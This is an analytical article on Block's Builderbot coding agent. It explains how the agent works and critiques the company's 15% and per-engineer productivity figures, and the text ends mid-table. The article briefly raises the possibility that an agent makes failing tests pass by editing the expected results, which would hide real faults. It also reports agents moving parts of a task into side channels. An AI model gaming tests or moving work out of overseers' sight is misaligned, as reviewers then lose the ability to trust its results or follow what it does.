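# Block's Builderbot and the claim that AI makes 15% of its production code changes

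## What Block announced in June 2026

Builderbot is an AI system that Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, built for its own software engineers. An employee describes a task in a chat message, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. Builderbot then writes the code and submits it for inclusion in the software that runs Block's services. In a statement dated 17 June, Block (2026) said Builderbot makes about 15% of all changes to that software. Most public information about the system comes from Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February and has since begun offering related tools to other businesses.

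Block started in February 2009 with Square, a service that let small businesses accept card payments. Square has since grown to more than 30 products, including payment hardware, staffing software and loans. More than 4.5 million sellers used it to take $250 billion in payments in 2025, according to Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Block's other large business is Cash App, a phone app that people in the United States use to send, spend, save, invest and borrow money. In December 2025, 59 million Cash App accounts made at least one transaction. Block also lists smaller brands on its home page, including Afterpay (purchases in instalments), the music service TIDAL, and two bitcoin hardware businesses, Bitkey and Proto.

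Block earned $10.4 billion in gross profit in 2025. Its gross profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $3.24 billion, 22% more than a year earlier, and Cash App reached 60 million monthly active accounts in September, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the results. A bad code change at Block can stop a shop from taking payments or show a customer the wrong balance.

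### The statement of 17 June

Block said that Builderbot carries out more than 200,000 operations a day. It put the number of pull requests that the system merges at roughly 1,500 a week, which it equated with "about 15% of all production code changes across Block". A pull request is a set of proposed edits submitted for review, and merging it means accepting those edits into the shared codebase. Production code is the software that runs a company's live services, as opposed to prototypes and experiments. Block did not define an "operation", which could be anything from opening a file to running a full set of tests, so the 200,000 figure shows little beyond the fact that the system is busy.

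The statement also included the claim that "what used to take months now takes days." Brad Axen, Block's head of AI capabilities, gave the only example, in which Block's engineers took days to ship a list of features that Square's sellers had been waiting months for. Builderbot did the repetitive work and the scaffolding (the routine supporting code that a new feature needs), while the engineers made the decisions that shaped the product. Axen did not name the features or say how many there were. The example fits the claim only loosely, because a feature can sit in a queue for months without needing months of work.

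Block said it needed the tool because its codebase is so large. It argued that most AI coding tools work well inside a single repository, which holds one project's code and history, but that none could work across Block's hundreds of services and hundreds of millions of lines of code. With Builderbot, an engineer on Cash App can change a Square service they have never touched, because the system already has the context of how that service works. Block added that Builderbot handles only source code and system configuration and has no access to customer data or payment information.

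Block had already reported the 15% share, as of early April, in its shareholder letter of 7 May, which it filed with its *Form 8-K* (2026). The letter is also a better guide than the June announcement to how the company, led by the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, wanted investors to understand Builderbot. Block opened the letter by arguing that a significantly smaller team using its own AI tools "can do more and do it better", and cited Builderbot as an example of engineering that had become faster and more reliable. It then linked this internal work to two AI assistants for customers, Moneybot in Cash App and Managerbot in Square, which it said were built on the same infrastructure.

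In June Block presented the announcement as a contribution to an open conversation about software engineering. It had built Builderbot on goose, its open-source agent framework, and wrote that it was "sharing how we built it". Its commercial interest has since become clear. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) reports that by November the company was offering other businesses Builderlab, a set of tools for teams that work with AI agents, and Buzz, an open-source workspace for people and agents. At that event, the journalist Paul Gillin explained that the business model is to give the software away and charge for a hosted version. 品傳媒 reported that Owen Jennings, Block's business lead, expected the fourth quarter of 2026 to be the first in which the company earned revenue directly from AI tools.

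### One change, from request to live service

To see what Builderbot does and what Block counts, suppose a café owner in Melbourne complains that Square prints the wrong date on receipts issued after midnight. In the usual process, someone at the company records the fault as a ticket, an entry in a task-tracking program such as Linear or Jira, and an engineer picks it up.

The engineer usually starts by creating a branch instead of editing the live software, according to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many companies store and review code. A branch is a separate line of work where edits leave the main version untouched. The engineer finds the lines that calculate the date, corrects them, and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded step with a short description. Ideally each commit holds one complete change, so a colleague can later undo it without undoing anything else.

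The engineer then opens a pull request, which gathers their description, the edited lines, the test results and the discussion in one place, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*. This commonly starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. CI can check that the program still works, that the code follows the house style and that it has no known security flaws. If the corrected date breaks the daily sales summary, and a test covers that summary, the failure appears in the pull request. The engineer then adds another commit and the tests run again. GitHub's *Continuous integration* says that once all the tests pass, the change is ready for a colleague to review or for merging. CI will not catch the broken sales summary if nobody wrote a test for it.

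A second engineer also reviews the edits and may ask whether refund slips have the same problem. Companies can set a repository to block a merge until a particular team or a set number of reviewers have approved it, or they can leave review to the engineer's discretion.

After approval, the engineer merges the pull request, which adds the correction to the shared codebase. The café owner may still see the wrong date that evening, because the company must first release the new version to production, the computers that serve its customers. Many companies release in stages so that they can withdraw a faulty version early. MIT Sloan divides modern software development into six stages: writing lines of code, organising them into files, committing changes, submitting pull requests, merging, and releasing the finished product. Block's figure of 1,500 a week is a count of merges, the fifth stage.

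Block compared merged pull requests with "all production code changes", so it appears to count each accepted change once, whatever its size. The receipt correction, which might be a single line long, would count as much as a new lending feature submitted as one pull request. The same feature would count twenty times if its engineers split it into twenty pull requests.

### Autocomplete, interactive agents and background agents

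AI can be used at different points in this process, and a percentage for "AI code" means little unless the reader knows which points it covers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, sorts the tools into autocomplete, interactive coding agents and autonomous coding agents.

Autocomplete is the oldest form. The engineer starts typing the corrected date calculation, the tool suggests how the line might continue, and the engineer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. GitHub's Copilot started this way in 2021. The engineer still decides what to change and where, and sees every line as it is added.

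An interactive agent takes over more of the work. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task in steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. An interactive agent works inside the engineer's editor. If the engineer tells it to fix the date on late-night receipts, it plans the change, edits the files, runs the tests, reads any failures and tries again. The engineer watches and can interrupt at any time. In a 2025 guide to its own products, GitHub calls this "agent mode" and compares it to pair programming.

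A background agent takes a ticket and works on it without a developer guiding each step. GitHub's version runs on a machine in the cloud, edits code on its own branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request, while the engineer can work on something else. GitHub describes developers as overseeing agent mode continuously, but overseeing the background agent when they review its pull request. GitHub keeps this distinction in its later *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, where the background agent can research a repository, draw up a plan and change the code before a pull request exists.

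Autocomplete and interactive agents mostly produce AI-assisted changes, which a person makes with some help from AI. Background agents produce agent-authored changes, which the agent writes from start to finish and a person at most steers or approves. The distinction is blurry in practice, because an engineer who gives an interactive agent one sentence and accepts whatever it produces has done no more than one who assigns a ticket to a background agent.

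Builderbot works mostly like a background agent. By Block's account, it takes a ticket directly from the tracking program, creates its own branch, edits the code, submits a pull request, follows the CI results and revises its work in response to feedback. These are nearly all the steps in the receipt correction. Strictly speaking, Builderbot is a layer above such agents. Block calls it an orchestration layer, software that assigns work to several agents and gives them the context, tools and machines they need. It also has some features of interactive agents. Employees start it by tagging it in Slack, the workplace chat program, and several of them can watch it research and plan in the same thread and redirect it as it works. Block emphasized this steering in its June statement, whereas in its May letter it had stressed autonomy, writing that people intervened only "to make the final decision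 to push to production".

Block claims a wider scope for Builderbot than GitHub recommended for its own background agent in 2025. GitHub's guide recommended that agent for changes of low to medium complexity in well-tested repositories, and listed massive rewrites and changes across several repositories as "not yet ideal". Block says Builderbot performs migrations across services, which often require making the same change consistently in many places. Agents have improved a great deal since that guide, so the claim is plausible. But the June statement does not break down the 1,500 weekly pull requests, so they could include many migrations or very few.

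### "AI writes 15% of production code"

Block's 15% figure is the share of production code changes accepted in a period that came from Builderbot. Block did not claim that AI writes 15% of its production code, which already runs to hundreds of millions of lines. Because the figure counts pull requests, a one-line correction counts as much as a large feature, so Builderbot's share of the new code could be far less or far more than 15%.

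The word "AI" is also misleading, because the 15% covers only one tool, Builderbot. Block said in the same statement that all of its engineers regularly use AI in their work, so much of the remaining 85% may well be AI-assisted too. That 85% would include a receipt correction that an engineer wrote with autocomplete or with an interactive agent other than Builderbot. AI also reviews code that it did not write. According to Block, Builderbot and other AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed production code changes in the first two weeks of April.

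Block's number is hard to compare with those of Spotify, Google or Microsoft, because a share of lines suggested by autocomplete and a share of pull requests merged by a background agent measure different things. Block gave no figure in June for the share of all its new code that came from AI tools of any kind.

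## How Builderbot works

### goose and the agent loop

Builderbot runs on goose, an agent framework that gives a language model the basic functions of a coding agent, such as opening files and running tests. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It can write a plausible correction for the café owner's receipts, but it cannot open the file that contains the fault or run the tests.

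The framework sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a short explanation and the inputs it needs. Typical tools search the code, open a file, replace some lines or run a command. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, in a fixed format the framework recognises. The framework carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool or the loop reaches a preset limit.

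For the receipts, the model might first request a search for code that formats dates. The search returns three files. The model requests the most likely one, then an edit to one line, then a test run. If a test fails, the error message is added to the conversation and the model can use it to try something else, though this doesn't guarantee a correct fix.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the framework has to send everything relevant each time. The model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Much of what Block has added on top of goose deals with this limit.

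Every tool also needs a connection to an outside program, such as a ticket tracker or a database. Without a common standard, ten AI applications and twenty programs could need 200 separate connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for these connections. Each program gets one small server that lists its tools in the standard form, and each AI application gets one client that reads these lists, so ten clients and twenty servers could replace the 200 connectors. Block wrote that the integration problems it met while building goose inspired its work on MCP with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The protocol also made goose usable by people outside engineering. According to Sequoia Capital's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, sales teams as well as engineers used goose to build their own applications without writing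 code.

Block began developing goose in early 2024 and released it to the public on 28 January 2025. Schwartz (2025) reported that day, in *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose as Jack Dorsey praises DeepSeek’s development*, that developers could adapt goose to their own purposes and run it with different language models. In December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Block joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Block contributed goose to the new body.

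Gradient Flow's *Can a single agent automate 90% of your code fixes?* gives some idea of what goose could do before Builderbot. It could handle small jobs on its own, such as tickets about known security weaknesses. It could partly document a sensitive model or partly define data features in a complicated Java system. For design critiques, it worked alongside a person. Its output also contained fabrications, including software libraries that did not exist. The most successful users quickly abandoned bad sessions and started again, because several fresh attempts still took less time than writing the code by hand.

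That way of working depends on a person noticing when a session has gone wrong. That person also has to choose the repository, set up a machine to run the code and explain how the service works. Block built Builderbot to do most of this preparation.

### One task across two businesses

Suppose a Cash App engineer wants the app to show a customer's tip separately from the rest of a payment. This example is hypothetical, but its steps follow Block's own descriptions. A Square service records the tip but sends Cash App a payment summary with only the total. The engineer has never worked on that service, so they would ordinarily ask the Square team to make the change and wait, or spend some days learning how the service works.

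Instead, the engineer tags Builderbot in a Slack thread and asks for the tip amount to appear in the summary. They could also write a ticket in Linear or Jira. Block does not say whether a person has to assign each ticket or the system selects some itself.

Builderbot first has to find the service that produces the summary, the file that defines what the summary contains and any other programs that read it. It then posts a plan to add an optional field for the tip, so that programs that do not expect one will keep working. A Square engineer following the thread points out that customers can change a tip after the card payment goes through, so the summary should use the final amount. This kind of fact may not appear in the code, and a shared thread lets someone who knows it tell Builderbot before it writes any code.

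Builderbot creates a branch, adds the field and writes a test for it. Before submitting the work, it can run the repository's formatting and testing commands. Block's *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence* explains that developers at large companies often leave these checks to CI because the test suites are big and running them by hand is a nuisance. An agent can run them before every submission, as long as it can find the right commands. Joah Gerstenberg wrote the post, which Block published on 2 April 2026, more than two months before the company's general announcement.

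Builderbot then opens a pull request and watches CI. Suppose one test fails because another Square service compares the summary with a saved copy that has no tip field. Builderbot reads the error, updates the saved copy and resubmits the change. That is the right fix here, but if the test had failed because of a real fault, changing the expected result would hide it. The tests would pass in both cases, so a reviewer has to check what Builderbot changed to make them pass.

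Block's accounts differ on when a person makes the final decision. In the April post, agents review the pull request and people then give final approval. In the May shareholder letter, the human decision comes one stage later, at the push to production. According to the June statement, Builderbot merges the pull requests. These accounts could all be true if a person approves the change, Builderbot merges it and a person then decides when to release it, but Block has not explained the rule. The April post and the June statement also don't specify whether the approver must belong to the team that owns the service. If the Cash App engineer could approve the tip change alone, the only human check would come from someone who did not know the service.

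### Dividing the work between agents

An orchestration layer can give each of these steps to a different agent. Block has not explained how Builderbot divides a task, but *Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail another Block system, which Cash App uses to repair faults in Moneybot. In that system, one orchestrating agent coordinates six others and gives each only the information it needs.

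In one case, a customer asked Moneybot about wire transfers and then asked whether their account was personal or business. Moneybot replied that it was personal, but it had guessed this from the conversation without looking it up. The repair starts with a ticket, which goes to two agents at the same time. The Reproducer tries to reproduce the fault on a test account, while the Diagnoser looks for the cause. The Fixer then proposes a change, the Verifier measures whether the change worked, and the Publisher opens a pull request with the measurements attached. The Review Addresser responds to comments from automated reviewers for a fixed number of rounds.

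It is hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because Moneybot may guess in one run and check in the next. If a fault appears in three runs out of ten, for example, a single run after a fix that does nothing still has a 70% chance of looking fine. Ten clean runs in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. The Reproducer therefore runs each conversation ten times to measure how often the fault occurs, and goes up to twenty if it appears only once. If the fault never appears, the system stops and leaves the ticket for a person. If a proposed fix does too little, the Fixer has to try a substantially different approach.

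Nguyen and colleagues reported that over about three months the Moneybot system helped produce more than 40 verified fixes and established that more than 100 reported faults no longer occurred. That is very few fixes compared with the 1,500 pull requests Builderbot merges each week, but each one needed repeated trials of whole conversations. Most of Block's code is conventional software, where a good test gives the same result every time and checking a fix takes much less work. The Moneybot system shows how Block's engineers design this kind of automation, with narrow roles and limits on retries, but it is not direct evidence of how Builderbot does it.

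### Where the knowledge of hundreds of services comes from

Block says that Builderbot "understands the full context of Block's codebase", including every service and convention. A model cannot read all the code before each task. At roughly ten tokens (fragments of text) per line, a hundred million lines would be about a billion tokens, far more than a context window holds. Builderbot has to find the relevant code each time, and the April post describes the notes and commands that Block provides for this purpose.

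The simplest are AGENTS.md files, which contain plain-text instructions for agents. Most coding agents load such a file automatically when they start work in a directory, and look for more specific ones as they move into its subdirectories. A file at the top of the Square payments code might explain the general conventions, while one further down covers only tips. Block's engineers often use these files to point to outside documents or to name related systems that have to stay compatible with the code. In the tip example, a line saying that Cash App reads the payment summary could save an agent a long search or keep it from breaking the app.

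An agent that enters the directory loads the whole file whether or not it needs it, so an agent correcting a spelling mistake would also load the instructions for refunds. Block therefore keeps more specialised guidance elsewhere. Code review checks, a pattern that Block took from the coding tool Amp, are separate instruction files that an agent loads only when it reviews a relevant change. Agent Skills are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, which an agent can load when a task requires them. Block's employees have written hundreds of skills and share them through an internal marketplace.

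Block has also tried to standardize the commands used across its repositories. Projects may use different commands to run their tests, and an agent working in an unfamiliar repository can waste many steps looking for the right one. Block addresses this with Just, a program that lets developers give short, standard names to longer commands. In every repository, "just fmt" should format the code and "just test" should run its tests, even if the underlying commands differ. Block was still introducing this standard when it published the post in April.

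These tools support the claim that an engineer can change a service they have never touched, but someone who knows the Square service still has to write down its peculiarities and correct the notes when the service changes. If nobody has recorded that tips can change after payment, Builderbot may still work it out from the code, or it may use the wrong amount and pass every test. Some services probably have much better notes than others, and Block has not published Builderbot's success rate by service.

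ZenML's *Agentic Code Reviewers as System Protectors* (2026), a summary and critique of Block's post, raises similar concerns. It argues that badly written notes could overload an agent or give it conflicting instructions, and that engineers have to learn when to use each mechanism. It also says Block does not explain what happens to repositories that do not fit the standard commands. These objections are reasonable, although human engineers also have to deal with outdated documentation and unusual repositories.

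### Reviewing changes that people wrote

The April post describes Builderbot mainly as a reviewer. In its June announcement, Block called it a "suite of AI-native tools", which helps explain how the name can cover both a system that writes code and one that checks it.

Gerstenberg argues for automated review on the grounds that a large company's software can deteriorate even when each team acts sensibly. A team that needs exchange rates may save a week by writing its own small service to fetch them, even though another team already maintains one. If ten teams do this, Block has ten services that could return different rates. A reviewer who knows only one team's code may see nothing wrong with that team's change. Gerstenberg writes that no engineer can now keep the whole system in mind, and proposes that Builderbot compare every change with a description of how the company's systems should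 fit together.

Block runs these reviews with a command called "sq agents review", which it has installed on every engineer's workstation and on the cloud machines where its agents work. The command finds the checks that apply to a change and starts a separate agent for each one. In the tip example, one agent might compare the new field with Block's general rules for data sent between services, while another looks for violations of the card industry's security standard. The agents work in parallel, and each needs only the instructions for its own check. The command then combines their findings into a single report.

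An engineer can therefore get the report before anyone else sees the code. On a pull request, the agents can finish their review before Block asks a person to look. Because the reviews run on Block's own hardware, the agents can also consult internal documents that the company might not want to give to an outside review service.

Agents regularly read reports of past incidents, company announcements and internal messages, and suggest new checks for people to approve. For example, if two failures in a month came from services that treated a missing tip as an error, an agent might propose a check for missing values in the payments code. Some of these checks are fixed rules that a program can apply exactly, and others need a model's judgement.

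Block compares the system to an immune system, which acts constantly and which people notice only when it fails. The comparison does not fit the rest of the post well, because people still approve each change. ZenML warns that this approval could become a formality, because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. The risk seems greater when Builderbot has also written the change. If the writing and reviewing agents rely on the same mistaken note about tips, they can make the same error, and the engineer then receives a faulty change with a favourable report. Separate agents with separate instructions reduce this risk but do not remove it. By mid-April AI tools were reviewing most of Block's proposed production changes, but Block's post gives no measurements of how well they catch faults.

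### Helping during incidents

Block also uses Builderbot for incident management, which means responding when a live service fails. Brad Axen discussed this in June 2026 on IT Ops Query, a podcast about running business software. According to the episode's summary, Block's site reliability engineers, who keep live services working, already use Builderbot this way.

Block's June statement does not mention incident support, so it is hard to tell how large Builderbot's role in it is. Some of the work would suit the system well. If tips vanished from Cash App one evening, the engineer on duty would need to know which recent changes affected the payment summary and which other services depended on it. Builderbot already has to identify dependent services whenever it plans a change. It could also prepare a pull request to undo the faulty change while the engineer checked the diagnosis. Gradient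 Flow placed incident support among the tasks that goose performed in partnership with a person. A payments company has good reason to keep a person involved, since a hasty repair can make an outage worse.

### What Builderbot can see, and what it costs

The main limit Block states is that Builderbot handles only source code and system configuration, with no customer data. That description is incomplete, because Builderbot also reads Slack messages and tickets, and its reviewing agents consult internal documents and incident reports. The exclusion of customer data probably means that the system has no access to the databases where Block keeps customers' records. But a ticket can quote a customer's complaint, and Block has not explained how it keeps such details out.

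The restriction also complicates incident work, because engineers usually diagnose a failure from logs (the records a service keeps of what it has done), which may include account numbers or payment amounts. Block has not said whether Builderbot works from logs with the personal details removed or leaves that part of the diagnosis to people.

Block does not apply the same limit to all its agents. Its Moneybot repair system reads the customer conversation in which a fault occurred. Nguyen and colleagues describe several precautions, including encrypted storage with restricted access and invented test conversations that contain none of the customer's words. They also had people decide what counts as good behaviour and which changes to release.

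Block's June statement and April post do not name the language models behind Builderbot or give the cost of a change. Builderbot's use of goose does little to identify the models, because goose works with many. The available figures suggest that an average change involves a lot of computing. If Builderbot performs 200,000 operations every day, it performs more than 900 for each merged pull request, or about 670 if the daily figure applies only to working days. These totals presumably include reviews and failed attempts, and nobody outside Block knows how large an operation is.

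Review may account for a good part of the cost. If a change triggers twelve checks and goes through three rounds of revision, it could need 36 reviews. ZenML makes the same general point and notes that Block has not compared the expense with the time its engineers save. Without that comparison, or the number of pull requests people reject, an outsider cannot tell whether Builderbot is a cheap way to make 1,500 changes a week.

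### Buzz and Builderlab

In July 2026 Block released Buzz, which grew partly out of problems with using agents in Slack. *Buzz!*, a Block engineering post, describes the company's first agent that worked inside Slack, which the post's author helped build. The post does not name the agent. It could be Builderbot, which also writes code and does research for teams where they talk, or something earlier. The author says the agent worked well but raised practical questions about whose login a shared agent should use and what should happen when a team wanted to switch to another model.

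Buzz, which combines workplace chat channels and threads with code storage and automated workflows, gives each agent its own identity. Every person and agent has a cryptographic key for signing what they do, and anyone else can check the signature. An agent's owner signs a limited authorisation, and the agent then signs its own messages and code, so the record shows both which agent made a change and who allowed it to. If an engineer lends an agent their own login instead, the record shows only the engineer. If an agent's key leaks, the owner can cancel the agent's access without replacing their own identity.

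Buzz does not depend on any one model or agent. Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) says that teams can use goose, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or an agent they built themselves. A team can change the model and keep the project's history and permissions. The engineering post describes a setup, often used by its author, in which one powerful model directs a group of cheaper, faster ones that research, write, test and review at the same time. The agents have also divided work in ways that nobody programmed, for example by recruiting one another and moving parts of a task into side channels.

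Groups of agents like this can do as many edits and test runs in an afternoon as people would do in months, so Block designed a new way to store code that many agents change at once. The company also wants each feature or bug to have its own temporary channel, which keeps the discussion, the rejected attempts and the final decision together. In the tip example, an engineer who wondered six months later why the summary used the final amount could find the Square engineer's warning there.

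Buzz was at an early stage when Block released it. SiliconANGLE reported that the first public version was 0.4.22 and that the mobile apps were unfinished. The approval gates, which make an automated workflow wait for a person's permission, were also unfinished. A company that wanted the human sign-off Block describes for its own code would have had to arrange it another way. Block had not published figures for Buzz's use outside the company.

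Builderlab followed in November. Faye writes that it builds on Buzz and offers developers agents they can customise through open-source plug-ins. Interviews at the launch covered security controls and a shift from giving agents one instruction at a time to leaving them tasks to do overnight. Faye also writes that Block first built these tools to run its own business.

Neither release appears to contain Builderbot. Block's two posts about Buzz do not mention it, and they describe Buzz as a place where people can use whichever agents they like. There is less evidence about Builderlab. It originated inside Block, so it could share code with Builderbot, but Faye links it to Buzz and gives no sign that it includes Builderbot. When Axen spoke to IT Ops Query in June, it was still undecided which parts of Builderbot might become open source as the system matured.

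Another company can therefore use goose to run agents and Buzz to organise their work, and could copy the review methods from the April post. It would still have to write its own notes, checks and skills, because the ones Block wrote describe its own services and would be of little use elsewhere.

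## What the 15 percent figure counts

### Block's figures from February to November 2026

The 15% figure is one of several measures of engineering work that Block has published, and each counts something different. An early measure was time saved. According to Sequoia Capital, Block tracked "manual hours saved by AI" every week and aimed for 25%. Its engineers reported saving eight to ten hours a week, which is 20% to 25% of a 40-hour week. An engineer who spent those hours on more of the same work would get 25% to 33% more done.

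In Block's prepared remarks for its earnings call on 26 February 2026, Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, reported a "greater than 40% increase in production code shipped per engineer since September". She gave this figure on the day Block announced its job cuts, to support the argument that a smaller company would move faster. Ahuja did not define "code shipped" in the remarks, so it could mean lines, changes or something else. In March, Fortune (2026) described the same rise as a 40% jump in "developer productivity", which is a stronger claim because engineers can ship more code without getting more done.

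The 15% figure first appeared in Block's shareholder letter of 7 May, which said AI made these changes "nearly fully autonomously". The letter also gave a figure for AI review and a new measure of speed, reporting that production code changes per engineer as of mid-April were "up over 2.5x compared to January".

The 17 June announcement repeated two figures that the May letter had dated to early April, the 15% share of production code changes and the 200,000 operations a day. It also gave a new figure of 1,500 pull requests a week. Either Builderbot's workload had barely changed in ten weeks or Block had reused its April numbers, and nothing Block has published shows which.

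Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in August, gives a much larger share than 15%, stating that AI agents helped with writing and reviewing "nearly all" of the company's production code changes in June. The sentence mentions Builderbot but gives no new share for it. Block's (2026) prepared remarks for the August earnings call include no measure of code. VectorShift's summary of the results reports a 150% rise in code changes per engineer since the start of the year, which probably came up when the executives took questions.

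Block reported its next results on 3 November. The Reuters report, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026), focused on Cash App, lending and the profit forecast. Neither it nor *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gave a newer figure for Builderbot's share of production code changes, so the last clearly dated figure is from early April. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the share could now be well above 15%.

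### How 15% and "nearly all" can both be true

The 15% figure covers only the changes that Builderbot wrote, while "nearly all" includes every change that an agent helped with, however little, so both can be true of the same month.

Suppose Block merges 100 changes. Builderbot writes 15 of them from start to finish. Engineers make another 80 with help from an agent, which may write anything from a single test to nearly all of the code. The last five involve no agent. Builderbot's share is 15%, while agents, including Builderbot, wrote or helped write 95%.

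Neither number measures how much of the work AI did. An agent might have written 10 of those 80 changes almost entirely, or 70 of them. The share of agent-written changes would be 25% in the first case and 85% in the second, and Block could publish the same two figures in both. If Builderbot's changes are as autonomous as Block says, the 15% is best read as a minimum for the share of changes written by agents at the company.

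The August sentence also combines writing with reviewing. AI tools already reviewed over 90% of change requests in April, so "nearly all" was a small increase for reviewing. Block had not previously given a company-wide share for writing. It did not say how much an agent had to help for a change to count.

The April review figure also has a different base from the June figure. It is a share of change requests, which include proposals that nobody accepted. The June figure is based on 1,500 pull requests that Builderbot merged.

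### From 1,500 pull requests to 10,000 changes

If 1,500 pull requests a week are 15% of all production code changes, Block makes 1,500 ÷ 0.15 = 10,000 changes a week. Both inputs are approximate. If the weekly count is between 1,450 and 1,550 and the share is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the total is between about 9,400 and 10,700. Roughly 8,500 changes a week therefore come from other sources, mostly engineers who use AI in some form.

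After the February cuts Block had just under 6,000 employees, so 10,000 changes a week is about 1.7 per employee. The rate per engineer must be higher, but Block's February remarks give only the total headcount. If Block had 2,500 engineers, a number chosen for illustration, that would be four changes a week per engineer, and Builderbot would have written 0.6 of them. That is a believable pace for a software company, so the June figures are at least consistent with each other.

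The earlier estimate of about 930 operations per merged pull request (200,000 × 7 ÷ 1,500) doesn't account for reviews. If Builderbot reviewed 9,000 changes a week as well as writing 1,500, its 1.4 million weekly operations would average about 133 per change written or reviewed.

### Changes per engineer

Block's most impressive measure is the 2.5-fold rise in changes per engineer between January and mid-April. But Block cut its staff by about 40% in late February, so the rate would have jumped even if the remaining engineers had produced only as many changes in total as the larger group did before.

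Suppose Block had 100 engineers in January who made 400 changes a week, or four each. It then lays off 40. If the remaining 60 still make 400 changes, that is 6.67 each, or 1.67 times the January rate. To reach 2.5 times the January rate, they would have to make ten each, or 600 in total. On these assumptions, Block's total number of weekly changes rose by half. That is a large increase for about three months, but far smaller than the headline 2.5-fold increase per engineer.

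The calculation depends on how many engineers actually left. Total output is the rise per engineer multiplied by the fraction of engineers who remain, which gives these results for different cuts:

| Cut in engineers | Changes per engineer if total output stays the same | Total output if changes per engineer rise 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times January | 2.0 times January |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.75 times |
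| 40% | 1.67 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | no change |

The 40% row assumes that engineering shrank as much as the whole company. Block may have cut its engineers by a smaller percentage, in which case total output was higher than that row shows, or by a larger one. Only a cut of 60% or more would mean that total output had not grown.

Block's spending is an indirect clue to how many engineers it lost. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an *Observer* report, puts product development spending at $636 million in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier. If the number of engineers had also fallen by 11%, a 2.5-fold rise in output per engineer would mean 2.2 times the total output. But product development budgets usually also cover software and computing, and heavy use of AI raises computing costs. Block could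 have lost far more than 11% of its engineers and spent part of the savings on running agents. 商傳媒 takes the lower spending and higher profit as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by the cuts, but the spending figure alone cannot establish that.

Headcount has the same effect on gross profit per employee, another figure Block likes to use. Fortune reported that it was $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. At the time, Block expected gross profit to grow 18%. With 40% fewer employees, that growth gives 1.18 ÷ 0.6, or 1.97 times as much per employee. Without the cuts, the same growth would have raised the figure to only $1.18 million.

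An average can also rise because of who leaves. Suppose six engineers on a team of ten make six changes a week each and the other four make one each. The team makes 40 changes a week, an average of four per engineer. If the company lays off the four, the remaining six still make 36 changes, and the average rises to six. Changes per engineer are up 50%, although total output has fallen and nobody works any faster. A company that chose whom to keep partly by how much code they shipped would see some of this effect, so the rise would be weak evidence that its AI tools had made engineers more productive.

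The rate per engineer also depends on who Block counts as an engineer. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Investor update summary* reports that Block's designers now write significantly more production code. If Block counts the designers' changes but doesn't count the designers as engineers, the rate goes up. Block may well benefit from designers who can fix a misplaced button themselves, but this would not make its engineers more productive.

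If Builderbot wrote 15% of the changes in April, its own changes make up at most a quarter of the rise since January. Changes per engineer averaged four a week in January and ten in April, an increase of six, and 15% of ten is 1.5. Builderbot's share of the increase is smaller if it was already merging changes in January. Without its changes, the April rate would still have been 8.5, more than double January's. The rest of the increase must come from a mixture of the smaller headcount, other AI tools, human effort and possibly smaller pull requests. Builderbot may also have helped indirectly, for example by shortening the wait for a review.

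Agents could plausibly lead to smaller pull requests. Engineers have a reason to combine several edits into one pull request, because each request takes some effort to describe, test and get through review. That reason weakens once an agent does most of this work. A team that used to deliver a feature in two pull requests and now uses five has raised its changes per engineer 2.5-fold without delivering anything extra, though this could still be an improvement because smaller changes are usually easier to review and undo.

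February's 40% rise avoids the biggest of these problems, because Block reported it before the cuts took effect. But we can't multiply it by the later 2.5-fold rise, because the two periods overlap in January and February. The April rate was 3.5 times the previous September's if the whole 40% rise came before January and Block used the same measure both times. It was only 2.5 times as high if the whole 40% rise came in January and February.

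### Whether the rate rose after April

Block wrote in May that "velocity continues to increase", but its own later figure does not show this. The mid-April figure, "up over 2.5x", could mean more than 2.5 times the January rate or more than 3.5 times. SiliconANGLE (2026) used the first reading, which is the more common one. The 150% rise that VectorShift reported in August also means 2.5 times the rate at the start of the year. So on the usual reading, changes per engineer were about the same in August as in mid-April, while on the other reading they had fallen.

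The comparison is rough, because "over 2.5x" could mean a somewhat higher number and the executives may have repeated an old figure in August. But a plateau would be unsurprising, because a single round of cuts raises changes per engineer once, and the rate then stays at its new level unless the remaining engineers keep speeding up. Block's June announcement also repeated April's figures of 15% and 200,000 operations, so it gives no sign of growth over the spring.

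A flat rate would still be an achievement if Block had kept up an April surge through the summer, but it would fit less well with the idea of a system whose benefits grow every month. Monthly totals of changes and engineers, which Block must have, would show whether the rate was flat.

### A share of changes and a share of lines

Even a precise count of changes doesn't measure how much code Builderbot writes. Suppose Block merges 100 changes in each of two weeks, with 15 made by Builderbot and the other 85 containing 50 lines each. In the first week, Builderbot makes small corrections, like the date on the café owner's receipts. In the second, it moves 15 services to a new version of a shared library. Builderbot makes 15 percent of the changes in both weeks, but its share of the code could differ.

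| | Week of corrections | Week of the migration |
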